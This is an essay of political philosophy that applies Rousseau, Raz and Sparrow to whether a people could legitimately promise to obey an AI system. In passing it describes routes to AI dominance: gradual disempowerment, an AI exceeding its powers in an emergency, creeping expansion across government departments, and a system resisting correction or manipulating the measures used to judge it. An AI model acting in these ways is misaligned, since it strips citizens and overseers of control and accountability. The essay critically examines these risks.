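Rousseau said that a king lives off his subjects and so has nothing to pay them with. An AI system that ran automated farms and factories could feed the whole country. Whether the food would count as payment depends on who owned the farms. If the citizens had paid for the machines and owned the land, the system would be paying them with their own goods, as Pharaoh did with the Egyptians' grain. But if a poor country contributed nothing and a foreign developer built everything, the citizens would receive something they didn't already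 own in exchange for their obedience, and Rousseau's argument that the ruler has nothing to pay with would fail.

The same change would make the citizens less safe. A king depends on his subjects for food, so he has some reason to keep them alive and working. A system that needs no labor or taxes from anyone has no such reason, which is the danger *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Under the fourth arrangement, the citizens could not dismiss the system if the food stopped coming. Rousseau's argument that a people gets nothing in return for its liberty is the weaker of his two arguments here. His objection to agreements that bind only one side still applies if nobody may enforce the system's duty to feed people.

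Rousseau also held that if a ruler's will always agreed with the general will, this could only be luck. AI alignment researchers are trying to produce such agreement deliberately, by building systems that reliably do what people want. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that researchers can now identify individual features inside commercial models, but cannot yet explain whole decisions or guarantee that a system able to resist correction will accept it.

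Better methods might change this, and a people could test the system against its own votes. Suppose the country runs the system alongside its ordinary referendums for some years, and the system picks the same side as the voters in all of 100 votes. By the usual statistical standard, the system could still disagree with the voters up to about 3 percent of the time. At 20,800 orders a year, that would mean up to about 600 orders a year that the voters would have rejected.

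No parliament agrees with its voters that often, so a record like this would be a strong reason to let the system draft laws, or even to let its orders stand until somebody objects. But it is a poor reason to end voting permanently, because nobody could then add to the record, while the system, the questions and the citizens would keep changing.

A king has a particular will, which favors some people over others. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could leave people freer than government by officials. They argue that algorithms have no will of their own, remove the need for human discretion, and are not affected by hunger or pride. But they add the condition that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, because the algorithm might otherwise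 just transmit the will of the people who made it.

If the developer can change how the system behaves with an update, the citizens are really obeying the developer. Its shareholders and managers may agree completely, but their common interest is still a particular one in relation to the country. All of Rousseau's premises about rulers then apply to the developer as they did to Louis XV, although the developer, unlike Louis, may be based in another country.

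A system might also develop a will of its own. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle have its own conception of the good, an idea of what is worth pursuing that it can form and revise. They do not think current systems have one, and developing one would most likely take deliberate design. The conception would also have to last, so a copy of a model that runs for several minutes is a poor candidate.

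For now, the premise that the ruler has a will of its own may well be false. But Rousseau feared that a particular will would be partial, and a system can be partial without having a will. Robodebt only did arithmetic, yet it disadvantaged people who had worked for only part of the year.

It also matters what kind of program the people votes for. If the citizens enact a formula that raises the price of water by a tenth whenever the reservoir is less than half full, they know when they vote what they are agreeing to. The machine that applies the formula belongs to the government and carries out a law. The citizens have not promised to want whatever somebody else wants tomorrow. Even if they declared the formula unrepealable, they would not have given themselves a master, and Rousseau would say that they could still repeal it.

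A large AI model does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction, but it should count as an agent with discretion for the purposes of Rousseau's argument, which depends on whether the people could have considered the orders before agreeing to them. No voter can read the model and find out what it will order in a war or a drought, although after training it may be as fixed as the water formula, in that the same input and settings give the same probabilities for each answer.

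### Premises about the people

Rousseau's claim that a will cannot bind itself for the future has to allow for treaties, which bind a people because the other party can refuse to release it. If a people decided to obey an AI system, it is hard to say who the other party would be.

The system itself can hold the citizens to their promise of obedience only if people can owe it something. If they can't, the citizens have made the promise either to one another, and can release themselves from it, or to the developer, in which case they have given themselves to a company. Grotius's argument requires someone to receive the people's liberty, so in this respect Rousseau's rebuttal works better against an AI system than against a king.

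Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe the kind of system that could receive such a promise. They take their account of a person from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good is a full and equal member of society. An artificial person of this kind could make valid claims on others, including a claim that they keep their word. As an equal member of society, it would be a citizen rather than a ruler. It would have a case for a vote in the referendum, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that artificial persons should simply have the same rights as human ones.

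The argument about children applies whether the ruler is a king or a program, because people born after the vote have not agreed to obey either. If anything, their position is worse under a program, since software need not die as a king does. A grant that named one version of the system would lapse when the developer retired that version, while a grant that also covered every later version would commit citizens to obeying something nobody had built yet.

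The argument about moral agency is different because it depends on whether the ruler needs subjects to carry out its orders. Rousseau's subject has to do this, so he shares his master's guilt. An AI system with its own machines might not need him. It could shut off a neighboring country's water without asking any citizen to turn a valve, and a citizen who was a child at the time of the vote would have done nothing wrong. The adults who voted for the system would still bear some blame, roughly as people do when they release a dangerous animal.

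Rousseau also worried that a man who renounces his liberty gives up even his duties, and this worry fits the case better. The country owed its neighbor water before the referendum, and it cannot cancel that duty by giving up its control of the valves. If its citizens voted never to touch them again, they wronged the neighbor on the day of the vote, even if the water happened to keep flowing.

A people that promises simply to obey dissolves itself, whatever its ruler is like. If the citizens agreed to settle every public question permanently by throwing dice, they would stop being a people just as surely as if they had promised to obey a king, even though dice have no will, favorites or ambition. Agreeing to obey a perfectly aligned AI system would have the same effect, because the citizens would not be making the decisions, even if those decisions were far better than the ones dice would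 give them.

### Who could make the promise

Rousseau did not think the whole world could decide as one people, which matters here because an AI system may affect people far beyond the country that votes for it. In the second chapter of an early draft of *The Social Contract*, now known as the Geneva Manuscript, he answered Diderot, who had written of a general will of the whole species, by denying that the human race forms a single society. If humanity were one body, Rousseau argued, it would have something like a common language and a common way of feeling, and its good would be more than the sum of everyone's private goods. He thought we get the idea of such a society from the smaller ones we already live in.

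On this view, a world referendum would repeat the case of the 110 neighbors who vote before they have agreed on anything. If five billion adults voted and 99 percent of them chose to obey an AI system, the other 50 million would have no duty to obey it. Each country could vote separately, but each vote would bind only that country's citizens. Chung and Schiff point out that AI systems reach across borders, while most governments have authority only within their own.

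Rost mentions an argument that nobody should build an AI system far more capable than human beings without humanity's consent. If Rousseau was right, no majority can give that consent, because humanity is not a single people that a majority could speak for. Every person would have to agree, or the world's peoples would first have to unite. G. D. H. Cole noted that Rousseau considered the possibility of a world federation, but none exists yet.

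### Power that nobody promised

A country can end up in much the same position as under the fourth arrangement without promising anything. Rost describes three ways this could happen even if the law limits a system to a few tasks. Legislatures may see that the system does those tasks well and vote to give it more. The system may exceed its powers in an emergency, and people may approve afterward because the action worked. The boundaries between tasks are also vague, so a system in charge of energy may soon be deciding questions about housing and transport.

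In one possible case, parliament votes every two years to let an AI system run one more of the government's twenty departments, and after forty years the system runs them all. Each vote was reasonable, and parliament could have reversed any of them. The people never promised simply to obey, so Rousseau's argument against that promise does not condemn any of the votes.

A system that nobody can remove any longer, and to which nobody ever gave final authority, would have no right to rule. In *The Right of the Strongest*, Rousseau imagined a brigand who surprises him at the edge of a wood. The brigand's pistol "is also a power", but it creates no duty to hand over the purse. The system would be in the same position, and the citizens would be entitled to take their power back as soon as they were able. They might not be able to, because a people can lose the ability to decide anything as a body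 without ever voting to give it up. That loss is part of what Rousseau meant when he said that a people dissolves itself by promising simply to obey.

Rousseau's argument about promises therefore does not cover drift, but some of his other writing does. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, lists four ways AI wears down the general will, none of which requires a promise: private companies take over public debate, people's habits become more individual, personal and collective wills grow weaker, and a technological despotism becomes possible. Tallent proposes better education about AI, public platforms for citizens to take part, and a renewed social contract in which citizens help make the choices about AI.

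Participation would help where changes happen because nobody asks the public. It would help less with the twenty departments, since elected representatives voted for every transfer. Rost thinks that kind of expansion calls for constitutional limits that are hard to change. Rousseau offers little support for such limits, because he denied that any law can stop a people from changing its mind. He could recommend that the country consult its citizens often, but his principles would still let them approve all twenty transfers.

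### Authority from results

The best case for obeying an AI system draws on the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which does not rely on promises either. Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people do what they already had reason to do. For example, a patient has reason to take the right dose of a drug. If he is more likely to get the dose right by following his pharmacist than by calculating it himself, he ought to follow the pharmacist, even though he cannot check the chemistry and never promised to obey.

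On this account, even if the country's grant were proved void, the citizens might have reason to obey the system if it made them safer, healthier and more just to one another than they could manage themselves. Rost considers this the most promising way to justify government by AI. But he points out that people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. They can do this fairly well with a central bank, because economists outside the bank can see whether it has kept inflation down.

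Rost argues that a ruler's record is much harder to judge when the ruler is far more capable than the people it rules. A powerful system changes so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it. It may also be able to predict and influence the measures people will use to judge it. People would then need better measures, and perhaps only the system could tell whether those were any good.

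This argument is partly true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when people can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so the safeguards must fail there. In practice, the gap might become that large for some questions but not for others. Citizens could count how many infants die each year without understanding a system's reasoning, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its foreign policy had prevented a war. Rost accepts something like this when he suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can judge the outcome.

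The arrangement he tested is milder than the third one on the ballot. People could override the system, and its mandate would need regular renewal. He also assumed that the system was trying to do its job. Even so, the arrangement failed at least four of his six tests, which included whether people can call the system to account and whether they can contest its decisions. In ordinary institutions, one safeguard can make up for another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but politicians can still replace its governor. With a system nobody can evaluate, several safeguards fail at once because they all depend on people being able to evaluate it.

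Even if the system's record were clear, Raz's account would not justify the fourth arrangement. Authority that rests on good results lasts only as long as they do, so a pharmacist who begins to make mistakes loses his authority over his patients. Raz also allowed that on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Rousseau would have counted lawmaking among them. A defender of the system could reply that this is much less obvious for water prices than for marriage, and that seems right.

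### A friendly master

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, thinks that people living under an AI system far more intelligent than they are would be unfree even if it treated them well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, relies on Philip Pettit's theory that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in his choices at will, whether or not anybody does. On this theory, a slave is unfree even if his owner is kind. Sparrow thinks that people would live as the AI system's pets because it could overrule them at will, and that they would have reason to flatter it and worry about its moods.

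Sparrow argues that people would be free only if the system could not act against them. In his view, building it so that it never wanted to harm anyone would not be enough, because it would still be able to, and people's freedom would depend on its continuing not to want to. He doubts that anyone could make a superintelligent system unable to act against people, and adds that fixing its aims permanently would be dangerous if they turned out to be slightly wrong.

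Sparrow's objection overlaps only partly with Rousseau's, because it concerns what the ruler is able to do rather than what the people have given away. It therefore covers drift, and also the first arrangement on the ballot if the system that drafts the laws is powerful enough to impose them. It applies less well to a people that swears eternal obedience to a weak program it could easily unplug. Rousseau would rightly object to that oath, because later citizens might believe it bound them.

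Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also implies we ought to hope that a perfectly good and all-powerful God does not exist, because such a God could interfere with us at will and we could not overthrow him. Few people who value freedom draw that conclusion. Luck suggests that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to stop us from doing something terrible. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to strike first at any alien civilization that has, or is close to having, a super-intelligent AI. He thinks it would be better if humanity's own friendly AI could prevent this.

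The example persuasively shows that being subject to a superior power need not be the worst thing that can happen, though Sparrow could accept this and still count such subjection as a serious loss. But it gives a people no way to recognize a system that would interfere only when it should, and Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be one. God also differs from the system in that people do not decide whether to create him.

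Luck's other comparison is with parents, who have power over their children that the children cannot control, and who mostly ought to have it. Rousseau discussed the same case at the beginning of *The Social Contract*. He agreed that a father has authority while his children need him to keep them alive. Once they can look after themselves, he wrote, they owe him no obedience, and the family stays together only if its members choose to. A people might have reason to accept a system's authority on those terms during a famine or a plague, but the fourth arrangement would not let them stop obeying once the emergency ended.
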